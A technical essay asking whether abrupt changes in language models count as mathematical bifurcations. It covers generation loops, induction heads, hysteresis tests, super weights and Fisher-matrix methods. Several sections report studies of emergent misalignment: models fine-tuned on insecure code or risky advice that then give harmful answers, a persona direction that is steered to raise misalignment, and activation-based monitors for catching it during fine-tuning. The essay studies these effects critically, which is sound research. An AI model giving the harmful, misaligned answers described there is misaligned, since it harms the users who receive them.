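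Every language model generates text in a loop, since each new token becomes part of the next input. But the text keeps growing, so the state never returns to an earlier value. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) limit the text to a window that drops its oldest entry at each step. They report that trajectories from slightly different starting points stay within bounds but separate in sudden jumps. This is evidence of sensitivity, but a bifurcation requires a control parameter and a threshold, and changing the starting point provides neither.

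Repeated paraphrasing avoids growth in another way, by using each complete output as the next input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), the texts settle into periodic cycles across several models and prompts, and changing the generation settings disturbs these cycles only slightly. These results make the long-run behaviour clear but don't indicate a threshold at which it changes.

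A bifurcation has a threshold that does not depend on how long the system is observed, but with ordinary sampling such a threshold may not be well defined. Farid studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models escape from repeating the same words. At low temperature T, the chance of escape in each cycle is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between the scores of the repeated token and its best competitor. Escape within N cycles therefore becomes likely at about T = Δ/ln N. If Δ stays at 5, this temperature is 1.09 for 100 cycles and 0.54 for 10,000. In the real models the gap first widens and then levels off, but the temperature needed for escape still falls as the text gets longer, so a model that seems permanently stuck may escape if it runs for longer.

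Jones obtains a true threshold by changing the loop. The prompt stays fixed, and the model's only other input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This average is the state, a list of 896 numbers for a small Qwen model, and the same map takes each state to the next. All possible averages lie in a bounded convex set that the map sends into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point.

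Jones could then check the conditions for a fold directly. At a temperature of about 0.77, a cycle that alternates between "is" and "it" disappears when the strength of an added vector reaches 0.0628. At that strength, one of the cycle's multipliers equals 1 to within about 3 parts in 10 trillion and the next largest is 0.037, so the critical direction is well isolated. No symmetry forces a different normal form, and both coefficients of the fold equation are non-zero.

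The conditions therefore hold in a trained language model, but for an artificial loop that differs from ordinary generation. Jones also tested whether the loop's behaviour predicts anything about the model's normal answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a larger Qwen model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which the loop was chaotic. The difference disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

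## Whether abrupt changes in language models are bifurcations

Jones showed that a fold was present by locating the cycle that was about to vanish and measuring its multiplier. Most reports of abrupt change in language models offer weaker evidence, typically a score that stays level, changes steeply and levels off again. A bifurcation can produce such a curve, but so can a phase transition, a fast but smooth change, or a threshold in the measurement.

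### Four explanations of a steep curve

A bifurcation has an exact threshold even in a tiny network. If it is a fold, slow recovery and hysteresis should accompany it.

In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes perfectly sharp only as the system grows without limit. Suppose two solutions compete for the posterior, as the pentagon and the hexagon did in the toy model of superposition, and their free energies differ by NΔ, where N is the size of the system and Δ depends on the control. The probability of one solution is then 1/(1 + e^(NΔ)), which falls from 90% to 10% as Δ rises by 4.4/N, or 0.44 for N = 10 and 0.0044 for N = 1,000. The curve is smooth at every finite size, and no eigenvalue has to reach zero. To test for a phase transition, researchers can check whether the curve steepens as the system grows.

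A change can also be fast but smooth. Take the two-weight network from the section on training conditions, with s = 1 and no weight penalty, and start both weights at the same small value. The product of the weights, p, follows

p′ = 2p(1 − p).

If the weights start at 0.01, p takes 3.5 time units to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If they start at 0.0001, p takes 8.1 units to reach 0.1 but still only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. On a plot of a long training run, this rise looks like a jump, but no control parameter changed and the weights just took a long time to leave a saddle.

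The last explanation is a threshold in the measurement. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability q, the model completes the task with probability q²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

This curve has no critical point. The model passes half the tests when its accuracy per step is 96.6%, but it would need 99.65% to pass half on a task of 200 steps. The apparent threshold therefore depends on the task length the tester chose.

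Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. A pass-or-fail score cannot establish a bifurcation or rule one out.

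### Induction heads and the amount of data

The best-known abrupt change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position. A later head, the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

Some evidence points to distinct stages. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two-layer transformers learned sequences where each token depends on the one before. The networks first ignored the context, then used the frequency of each token in it, and finally used the frequency with which one token followed another. Researchers found a similar order on a task involving handwritten characters.

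A rival account is that many heads change gradually and their contributions add up. The whole model's score would then improve gradually even if one head's curve looked steep. But it would also improve gradually if every head switched abruptly at a different time, so we can't infer how individual heads change from the model's curve. Within one circuit, the parts' contributions multiply instead. If copying and matching each improve from 10% to 50% to 90%, their product goes from 1% to 25% to 81%, a steeper curve than either part's. Wang and Murfet usually found only one or two induction heads in their small models, so averaging over heads would hide little there, though it could hide a lot in a model with dozens.

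Timing does not establish whether a change is a bifurcation either. Theorists have calculated that an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer forms in two stages, one with a duration proportional to the sequence length L and the other to L². But Lavie and colleagues point out that a smooth crossover would have equally definite timescales.

Their own theory isolates the copying part. A single attention head receives a sequence of random tokens and must output, at each position, the token before it. Lavie and colleagues calculate the posterior over the head's attention pattern G and look for solutions of the form

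G = c₁ (1/L) + c_G (G*/√L).

The 1 in the formula would be a matrix of ones, and G* is the pattern that attends only to the previous token. The coefficients c₁ and c_G are order parameters, measured quantities that indicate which regime the system is in. The head attends equally to everything when c₁ is large and copies when c_G is large. The control parameter is the number of training examples, P.

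The result depends on the function that turns attention scores into weights. With softmax, which real language models normally use, the effective potential has two minima over a range of P. They are equally deep at about P = 300, where the preferred pattern switches and the loss drops suddenly. With linear attention, the head does not use the context at P = 20 and attends to all of it equally by P = 100. The copying pattern begins to appear at about P = 300 and sharpens gradually until about P = 800. Lavie and colleagues checked the transition by sampling from the posterior and by training with Adam, a standard optimiser.

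The early change in the linear case is a pitchfork in the effective potential, because minima away from zero replace the minimum at zero. The softmax switch is a phase transition in the physicists' sense. Like the switch from pentagon to hexagon, it is not a fold. The calculation relies on the model's width and the sequence length going to infinity.

The abrupt change might still show hysteresis if training kept the old pattern until that pattern's minimum in the effective potential vanished. To test this, one could train a network on 400 examples, remove half of them, continue training and see whether the network still copies. The outcome is hard to predict because, as Lavie and colleagues note, training moves the weights and does not follow the slope of this potential.

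Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a much smaller model than usual, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that learned Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the average length of the words it produced, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and the variety of its vocabulary. These measures changed together early in training, as the model's output went from fragments to words, but the training and validation losses showed no transition.

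They present this agreement as evidence against a measurement artefact. But all the measures come from the same generated text, so they are not independent. Counting correct words also produces a smaller version of the 20-step effect, because every letter in a word must be right. Raising the accuracy of each letter from 70% to 90% raises the share of correct five-letter words from 17% to 59%. The smooth loss is at least as consistent with this measurement effect as with a reorganisation of the network.

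### A sudden turn in the weights during fine-tuning

The cases closest to the engineer's problem involve an already trained model that changes again during fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

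Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment with a very small change to the weights (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to it. At rank one, the added matrix is baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For any layer input x, it adds (aᵀx)b to the output, which is always a multiple of b.

According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, across several model families and sizes. The transition showed up both in the fine-tuned weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling the learned update. Scaling the update is a causal test of its direction, but it does not establish that the unscaled model's behaviour jumped when the direction formed.

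The evidence in the weights is a turn in the vector's path. The measure of the turn at each step is the cosine of the angle between two displacements from the vector's current position, one to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. The cosine is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angled turn and +1 for a complete reversal.

A path can turn like this without a bifurcation. If training first increases one component of b until it levels off, and then increases another, the path turns through a right angle even though both components change smoothly. Noise also affects the measure, which averages about +0.5 for a vector with many entries that has stopped moving and jitters independently around a fixed point.

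*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) measures behaviour instead, dividing the overall change in a model's answers into different aspects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment made up only about 3% of that change and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. The size of the gradient also peaked before the behavioural transition. An alarm based on the gradient would therefore go off early, which may be useful, but it would not mark when behaviour changed.

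Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the turn on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. A spike in the cosine appeared at about step 200 of the first phase, but they found no corresponding change in misalignment, and later phases had no such spike. The vector's path became more erratic with each phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. (The misalignment curve they cite for the comparison comes from a run with a rank-32 update, while the spike comes from the rank-one run, so the comparison is looser than it should be.)

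Rao and colleagues ignored displacements smaller than 0.0035 to limit the effect of noise. Even so, their result makes the case for treating the turn as a sign of the behavioural change much weaker. If the turn marked a bifurcation that controlled behaviour, the turn and the behavioural change should at least coincide in a close replication.

### Did the behaviour jump?

A steady decline in alignment can look like a late, steep rise in misalignment because of how misalignment is measured. Usually, a second language model judges each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is reasonably coherent. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. As the average falls from 90 to 60, the share below 30 rises only from almost zero to 2%. That share reaches 16% when the average falls to 45, and 50% when it falls to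 30.

The judge's scoring can make this worse. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that the judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly measured how often the judge gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a continuous measure, the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to a misaligned answer and an aligned one.

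*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the two kinds of measure on three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of the models' answers counted as misaligned. But fine-tuning had shifted their preferences towards the misaligned answer in 49 or 50 of 50 fixed pairs of answers, and in nine of ten further pairs. The pairs came from the medical model's output, so some agreement is unsurprising, especially for that model. Still, fine-tuning shifted preferences on nearly every question but moved only about a third of the answers past the judge's threshold.

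Misalignment also changes fairly smoothly across models with different training losses. In most cases that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, it grew roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, including repeated rises and falls, to see whether a model could learn the narrow task and remain better aligned. If two stable solutions existed at the same training settings, different schedules might have reached different ones. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked the models more questions, so they found no convincing alternative. They acknowledge that the runs may have reached different minima that all cause misalignment.

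The clearest evidence of sudden behavioural change comes from Schreiber and Goldstein. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and scored each completion from 0 to 10. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds they tried. In one run of the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment from the control stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40, then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. The difference is an average of graded scores, so a single pass mark cannot explain the sharp change.

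However, Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint only about every five steps, or roughly 640 examples at 128 per step, so a fast, smooth change would look the same as a sudden jump. The timing also varied between seeds. The last safe checkpoint for the 235-billion-parameter model was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

"Safe" here means that the gap was not statistically significant, which adds another threshold. If a gap grows steadily from the start, quadrupling the number of independent completions halves the smallest detectable gap, so the gap appears to begin in half the time. The step at which misalignment becomes detectable is not a critical value of anything in the network, though early stopping can still work as a precaution.

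A good order parameter would help separate these possibilities. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, propose one based on activations. They tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven alignment-related directions during fine-tuning. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation, compared with 14% if all seven had contributed equally. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 2.0% of the others.

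We would expect a dominant axis near a bifurcation, where a single slow variable remains, but a common trend during fine-tuning would produce one too. Harmless fine-tuning also moved the models substantially in this space, and Nghiem and colleagues needed the whole seven-number profile to distinguish it from harmful fine-tuning.

### Scaling a direction in the activations

Nadaf tested a direction causally, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model not yet fine-tuned into misalignment. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The average differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

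Adding this subspace to the activations at five increasing strengths made 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the answers misaligned, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent at every strength. A random vector of the same size had no effect. So the subspace controls behaviour, but a single jump affecting every answer would not produce the intermediate rates. Each question may still have its own sharp threshold, which averaging over questions smooths out. Plotting the continuous preference for each question against the strength would settle this.

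Nadaf also measured the exponent with which the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. The exponent is 2 at an ordinary minimum and 4 along the critical direction at the onset of a pitchfork. It was 2.001 along weight directions taken from the updates of misaligned models and 2.002 along random directions. The fitting method gave 4.00 when Nadaf planted a quartic loss, so it would have detected a flat direction. The total curvature along the misaligned models' directions was 6.9 times that along the random ones.

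This is good evidence that the original model was not at a degenerate critical point. It does not cover the weights the model passed through during fine-tuning, where a curvature could in principle have fallen to zero. It also does not test the view that weights are controls, which concerns the stability of activations rather than the shape of the loss.

Another result favours a smooth response. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would affect the continuous measure for each question. These calculations predicted how far the measure moved later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and the slope of the relation was almost the same at step 20 and step 375. If the weights had crossed a bifurcation between those steps and behaviour had reorganised, a forecast from the starting point should have become much worse. However, these runs used insecure code, which made at most 5.2% of this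 model's answers misaligned, and the forecast worked about as well for the educational version.

The experiments also show that finding a direction in the activations that changes behaviour is not enough to identify which combination of weights to hold fixed. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, although it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Preventing the weights from updating along the same subspace left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments trained different sets of weight matrices.

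### Tests of hysteresis

Rao and colleagues designed their loop of risky, safe and risky advice partly to look for hysteresis, and at first they seemed to have found a strong case of it. After the first risky phase, only 40 safe examples reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned when the risky data returned.

The realigned model seemed to be protected by its history only because the safe answers in one dataset happened to be much longer than the risky answers in the other. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again.

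A loop of this kind also differs from the test that the cusp suggests. In that test, an experimenter would raise the proportion of risky data in small steps, training until the model settled at each proportion, then lower it in the same way and record where behaviour changed in each direction. The loop switches between entirely risky and entirely safe data, so it skips the intermediate proportions where both states might be stable.

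*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another effect of training history. A model that has already received alignment training realigns faster when it is trained on the same kind of data again, even if later fine-tuning has weakened its safe behaviour. The earlier training changes how fast the model realigns but not where it ends up, so this effect is not evidence of hysteresis.

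*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the most explicit test of end states. Its control parameter is β, which scales the preference term in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The order parameter, the model's average preference for the correct answer on a few logic questions, ended at +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, with five seeds per group.

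That result can reasonably be called path dependence, but it is less certain that it shows hysteresis in the sense of bifurcation theory. The detour involved twice as much training, so a comparison with 400 steps at β = 0.01 is needed to separate the effect of longer training from that of the higher β. The models may also not have settled. If the influence of the starting point fades with a time constant of 400 steps, 61% of it remains after 200 steps, and the two paths would end at different points even if there were only one stable state.

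Pollanen's sweep over 13 values of β raises similar doubts. The logic score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but slightly negative at 0.009. These scores lie between −0.06 and +0.16, and the standard deviation between seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, so several of the sign changes could be noise. The variation between seeds peaked near β = 0.006. Large fluctuations are one of the catastrophe flags, but five seeds give only a rough estimate of variance. Of the other two models, LLaMA-2-7B showed no such change in logic, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly. Pollanen uses the physics terms descriptively and claims no critical exponents.

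Testing for slow recovery would also be useful. An experimenter could push the weights slightly at successive checkpoints, count the training steps until behaviour returned to its previous course, and check whether the count grew as the fold equation predicts. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* proposes a related test, which perturbs alignment training at different checkpoints and measures how long the effect persists. It predicts a kink in that persistence at the critical point.

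Such a test should track the weights as well as the behaviour, because an old behaviour can return without the weights returning to their old values. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a behavioural change into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The old behaviour often returned to a substantial extent, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%, so the behaviour returned through other changes to the weights. This result is compatible with a bifurcation surface, which a path through weight space can cross in many places, but it is equally compatible with behaviour being a smooth function of many weights.

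### Moving through weight space

Another approach is to change a trained model's weights directly, without further training, and measure the effect. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Chen, Wei and colleagues call the flat region a basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise describes the edge of a safety basin as step-like.

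Whether basins appear can depend on the measure, which weakens them as evidence for critical thresholds. Chen and colleagues found them mainly with pass-or-fail benchmarks, and the landscape was smooth when they used likelihoods. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that safety basins persist with a different harmfulness detector and a different set of questions, but both detectors classify each answer as safe or unsafe, so this check does not test whether the basins come from the binary scoring.

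The way a model produces text also adds thresholds. If it always chooses the most probable token, a smooth change in the weights has no visible effect until another token becomes more probable and replaces it. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the abrupt changes, because inside the basin the models often reworded their answers and still got them right. This shows that a correct answer can survive changes in wording, but such robustness does not require a bifurcation at the basin's edge.

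*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a smooth alternative to a bifurcation. It models alignment as depending on a few sharp directions in weight space, with the loss of alignment growing as the square of the distance moved along them. If a direction has curvature 100 and a language model fails a test when this loss passes 0.5, the model will pass up to a distance of 0.1 and fail beyond it, even though the loss grows smoothly throughout.

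Random noise is also a poor way to find such directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight moves the model a total distance of about 250, but typically only 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. A basin can therefore be very narrow in a few directions even if it is very wide in almost all the others. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, even the smallest step they plotted along it destroyed all the abilities they tested.

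They also followed the straight line from a model's original weights through its fine-tuned weights, the nearest thing here to interpolating between checkpoints. The basin was about as wide along the direction of benign fine-tuning as it was for random noise. But when they followed the direction of ten fine-tuning steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. A fine-tuning direction can therefore damage one ability and largely spare others. The measurements used pass-or-fail scores, however, so the sharpness of the collapse is weak evidence of its cause.

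Hysteresis cannot appear in experiments of this type. Once the weights are fixed, a model that starts afresh on each input gives the same distribution of answers regardless of how the weights reached their values. Hysteresis could appear only if training continued or if the model ran in a loop that carried its state over from one setting to the next.

### Single weights that ruin a model

In the most extreme case, setting a single weight in an early layer of Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, reduced average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in other models at the positions Yu and colleagues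 had published.

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 214-fold | 70.1% | 35.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 3,663-fold | 60.7% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | about 4,400-fold | 73.3% | 60.5% |

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how badly a model predicts text. For Llama-7B, the 214-fold increase means that the loss rose from 1.7 to 7.1. OLMo-7B's perplexity worsened even more, but the model still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly, so how severe the damage appears again depends on the measure. The accuracy for Llama-7B is an average over seven benchmarks, while the other two rows use a single set of science questions.

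The mechanism that Yu and colleagues found needs no threshold. The weight multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one, which later layers carry through the rest of the network. The layer's output is a weighted sum, so the weight's direct contribution to it is proportional to the weight's value. Removing the weight reduced the enormous activation by 75% and made common words such as "the" much more probable. When the researchers restored that activation by hand, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so its loss explains only part of the damage.

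Setting a weight to zero is also a large change, and comparing the model only before and after it cannot reveal a bifurcation in between. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some amplification slightly improved accuracy. A test for a threshold would use many factors between 0 and 1 and record the loss at each.

The size of a weight also does not identify whether removing it will disrupt a model. Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five further models and found no measurable effect. They then tried to use super weights for fine-tuning. In OLMo-1B, training only the 4,096 largest weights reduced accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised it to 64.2%.

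## Whether normal forms add anything to measuring sensitivity

Yu and colleagues found the super weights without using bifurcation theory. An engineer could also work without it, by measuring how strongly a model responds to each combination of weight changes and holding the most influential combinations fixed. If that works, normal forms are useful only if they predict more than such measurements do.

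### Lengthening the observation time

*Sloppy model analysis identifies bifurcation parameters without normal form analysis* (Anderson and Transtrum, 2023) shows that measurements alone can identify the parameters behind a bifurcation. It starts from the observation that many models are "sloppy", meaning that a few combinations of parameters, called stiff, strongly affect the output, while the rest, called sloppy, barely affect it. Moving one unit along a stiff direction can change the output as much as moving a million units along a sloppy one.

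They first simulate a system at its bifurcation, sample its output at several times, and compute the Jacobian J, whose entry J_kj is the derivative of the kth sample with respect to the jth parameter. If each sample has an independent random error of variance 1, the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue is the squared change in the samples per unit of movement along that combination.

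Anderson and Transtrum then spread the same number of samples over a longer time and repeat the calculation. They call this method time-widening information geometry. A direction is hyperrelevant if its eigenvalue grows, relevant if it stays the same and irrelevant if it shrinks. The terms come from the renormalisation group, a method in physics for finding which details of a system still matter at larger scales. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, 2021) reviews how the renormalisation group's relevant and irrelevant directions are connected to stiff and sloppy ones.

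Their introductory example has one output and three parameters:

y(t) = θ₁ + exp(−θ₂t) + exp(θ₃t).

The derivatives with respect to the three parameters are 1, −t exp(−θ₂t) and t exp(θ₃t). The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the sums of their squares. With θ₂ = 1 and θ₃ = 0, these entries are as follows.

| Parameter | Samples at t = 1, 2, 3 | At t = 2, 4, 6 | At t = 10, 20, 30 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
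| θ₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 | Relevant |
| θ₂ | 0.23 | 0.079 | 0.0000002 | Irrelevant |
| θ₃ | 14 | 56 | 1,400 | Hyperrelevant |

The parameter θ₁ shifts the final value by the same amount however long we wait. The exact rate of decay, θ₂, stops affecting the output once the decay is over. θ₃ determines whether the output settles, because any positive value makes it grow without limit.

The same pattern appears in the normal forms. Anderson and Transtrum simulated the pitchfork x′ = rx − x³ with five extra higher-order terms, starting from x = 2. When they observed it for less than about 10 time units, the leading eigenvector consisted mostly of the highest-order term. When they observed it for longer, the eigenvector consisted almost entirely of r, and only its eigenvalue grew. By then the starting value had become the least influential parameter, which they use as a sign that the simulation has run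 long enough.

The sensitivity to r at the threshold can also be derived exactly. For a state that starts on the stable side, this sensitivity approaches simple limits over long times.

| Bifurcation | Sensitivity of the state to r | Effect of doubling t on its square |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | t/3 | Quadruples |
| Supercritical pitchfork | 0.35√t | Doubles |
| Transcritical | 1/2 | No change |

The method also finds the critical direction in the two-neuron network from earlier, with the network exactly at its threshold and tanh treated as linear. The network starts in the critical pattern (2, 1), and J contains the derivatives of both activations at every step with respect to the four weights. After 10 steps, the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ is 8° from the critical direction, and its eigenvalue is 13 times the next largest. After 100 steps, the angle is 1° and the ratio is about 1,100. The calculation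 uses no normal form, and the starting pattern is the only eigenvector of W it uses. Almost any other starting state would lead to the same direction over a long enough run. Hazelden and Shea-Brown's theorem explains why the method works, but an engineer could use the method without knowing the theorem.

### Equations that are not in normal form

Most equations are not in normal form, so Anderson and Transtrum also tried the method on some whose bifurcations are not obvious. One of them, x′ = r ln x + x − 1, has a transcritical bifurcation at r = −1 that is hard to see without a change of variables. One eigenvalue stayed the same while the others shrank, and its eigenvector pointed almost entirely along r.

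They read the codimension from the number of eigenvalues that do not shrink, after correcting for two effects described below. This can give the wrong answer. Their harder example replaces the 1 with a parameter α. Near r = −1 and α = 1, the eigenvalue for α grows and the one for r stays the same, so they conclude that the codimension is two. Write u = x − 1, R = r + 1 and δ = α − 1. The equation is then approximately

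u′ = ½u² + Ru − δ,

and substituting w = u + R gives

w′ = ½w² − (δ + ½R²).

This is an ordinary fold whose only critical parameter is δ + ½R², so its codimension is one by the usual definition. To first order, r only moves the place where the two fixed points merge.

The analysis was more informative for the Rössler system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Anderson and Transtrum approached the onset of chaos by varying a parameter *b*, but the leading direction consisted mostly of a different parameter, *a*. Simulations at many nearby settings confirmed that a much smaller change in *a* than in *b* is enough to cross the boundary. Someone who knew only that *b* had been changed before the transition would have missed the stronger effect of *a*.

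### Corrections and limits

A parameter like θ₁ moves the fixed point without causing a bifurcation, but its eigenvalue does not shrink. Anderson and Transtrum therefore locate the fixed point numerically and subtract it from the trajectory.

Oscillations need a different correction. As in the Neimark–Sacker networks, a small change in speed moves a circling state increasingly far from where it would have been. At radius 1, the sensitivity to angular speed equals the elapsed time t, which grows faster than the sensitivity at the fold. In a Hopf bifurcation, this sensitivity produces a second growing eigenvalue, which makes the codimension appear to be two. The usual solution is to change coordinates so that the period becomes a separate parameter.

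The choice of units matters here, as it did for the two-neuron network, because the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix depend on how one writes the parameters (*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, 2015). Measuring θ₃ in thousandths divides its entry in the table by a million, so at first it looks like the least important parameter. Doubling the observation time still quadruples the entry, so it eventually becomes the largest again, but a poor choice of units means the method needs a longer simulation.

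Long simulations accumulate rounding errors and are informative only if the system is close to its threshold. With the pitchfork at r = 0.01 or −0.01, the leading eigenvalue grew for observation times between about 10 and 100 and then levelled off or fell. The subcritical pitchfork has to be approached from its stable side, or the trajectories run off to infinity. The method cannot analyse saddle points, and in chaotic systems the boundary between regimes can be fractal, in which case no direction is perpendicular to it.

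For an engineer, the most serious of these limits is having to start near the threshold. Anderson and Transtrum usually knew where the bifurcation was before they began. Their method identifies the parameters that control a bifurcation once someone has found it, and a normal-form calculation also requires the bifurcation to be found first.

### Large sensitivities without a bifurcation

The circling state shows that sensitivity can be large and growing without a bifurcation. Slow motion can also produce such sensitivity, so Hazelden and Shea-Brown treat amplification as a sign of a narrow learning channel, not as proof of a bifurcation.

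Computer arithmetic can also produce large sensitivities. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) follows small disturbances through the layers of a language model. Disturbances of size 0.1 grew most along the directions that the Jacobian ranks highest. Disturbances of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew by a similar, very large factor in every direction, including a random one, because rounding errors had swamped the real differences. Measuring sensitivity with steps this small would make the model appear very sensitive, and about equally so in every direction.

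Even an accurate measurement of sensitivity may not locate what controls behaviour. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) defines a Fisher matrix G for a model's activations, such that a small change δ in them shifts the output distribution by about ½δᵀGδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The leading directions of G are those in which a change of a given size shifts the output most, but they may not carry the information that the model uses.

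*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B by moving parts of the activations from one text to another. Replacing the leading Fisher directions with those of the second text left the model's top prediction unchanged 96% of the time. Replacing everything else instead left it unchanged only 12% of the time, and the model made the second text's prediction 52% of the time.

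One possible explanation is that the two texts' activations hardly differ along the sensitive directions, so those directions contribute little despite their sensitivity. Similarly, training may have moved a model's weights a long way along a moderately sensitive direction and hardly at all along the most sensitive one.

### Measuring models with billions of weights

For a model with 7 billion weights, JᵀJ would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store. Matrix-free methods don't need to store the matrix because they only use its product with a vector. To multiply a direction v by JᵀJ, one computes how the activations change when the weights move along v, then passes that change back to the weights as if it were an error signal. Repeating this multiplication usually converges to the leading eigenvector.

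The Hessian H can be handled in the same way. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, shift the weights slightly in both directions along v and compare the gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

Each product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient calculations. The Lanczos algorithm combines a series of these products to estimate the eigenvalues, starting with the most extreme. Granziol and Juarev used ten steps of it, equivalent to about 20 gradient calculations, to estimate the spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one product took 22 seconds on eight processors. *HessFormer* (2025), an earlier tool for distributing the calculation, took 90 seconds per product on a smaller batch.

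The step size ε has to be chosen carefully. In a model with 160 million parameters, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. They disappeared at 0.00001, where rounding errors dominate, and at 0.01, where the formula averages the curvature over too wide a region.

Granziol and Juarev also tested a popular shortcut that ignores interactions between layers. On a small Qwen model, the shortcut's error was 94% as large as the correct answer. On a model fine-tuned to write code, its answer was almost unrelated to the correct one in most layers. They tested random directions, so the error may be smaller for the leading directions. Even so, an engineer who looks for important weights one layer at a time could miss combinations that span several layers.

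These methods work better when the weights are treated as control parameters than when they are treated as the state. In the first case, the critical direction is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the easiest to find. In the second, it is the eigenvector of the Hessian with the eigenvalue closest to zero, which is among the hardest.

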